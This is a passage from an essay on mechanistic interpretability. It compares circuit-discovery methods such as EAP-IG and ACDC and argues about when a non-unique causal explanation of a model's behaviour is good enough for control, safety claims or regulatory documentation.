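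A good benchmark result also doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance on the 2025 benchmark. But on their copying task, EAP-IG circuits retained 2–15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while ACDC circuits with the same number of connections retained 79–99%. They suggest that EAP-IG, which ranks each connection separately, can select connections that don't join up into a working circuit.

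Testing a method on transformers with two known rules shows whether it can tell that two mechanisms differ, which is easier than identifying the components responsible for each. A method could pass that test and still credit the wrong head or MLP block within each mechanism. Pretrained models may also contain more redundancy than models built to a specification, so recovering a planted circuit is better viewed as a minimum requirement for a method than as proof that its attributions are right.

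### When a non-unique explanation is good enough

A pragmatist would reply that uniqueness doesn't matter. Joshi and colleagues attribute a position of this kind to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who would judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Suppose one team can predict from a late MLP block when a model is about to lose confidence, and can correct this on new prompts by scaling the block's output, without changing other behaviours. Another team achieves the same with two attention heads. Neither team has made a mistake, and two ways to correct the problem are better than one. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If two explanations support the same predictions and corrections, the user would gain nothing by insisting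 on one of them.

This argument holds when the intended use resembles the tests and the user can check the result directly. For example, someone might adjust the confidence of one fixed model on a familiar kind of question. If the adjustment improves calibration on held-out questions, it has succeeded, even if changing another part of the network could have had the same effect.

It fails when an explanation is used for something it wasn't tested on. In the example that opened this section, the two explanations of the MLP block agree about Paris's lead over Lyon but disagree about Lyon's lead over Rome. A correction tested only on the first lead could have unexpected effects on the second. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on a practical task supports a broader conclusion only if we can rule out explanations that would pass that task but fail the real one.

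Finding one component that can control a behaviour is not enough to ensure that the behaviour can't occur. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the same change, disabling one leaves the other able to produce it. Preventing the behaviour therefore requires knowing about every component that can cause it.

Successful control also doesn't help when people need to agree on what is responsible. Mahale's study concerns the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An explanation in that documentation is of little use if a second competent analyst would file a different one. The same problem affects a scientific claim that late MLP blocks, rather than attention heads, produce a regularity. Successful control through an MLP block doesn't support that comparison, because control through the heads might work equally well.

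A researcher who can't single out one explanation can still report what the remaining ones have in common. If every circuit that passes the tests includes at least one of the last three MLP blocks, but no particular block appears in all of them, the evidence supports the claim that at least one of the three is needed, but not that any particular one is. This conclusion depends on how thoroughly the researcher has searched for alternatives, so they should look for a circuit that avoids all three blocks, as Chen and colleagues did when they penalised the reuse of connections.
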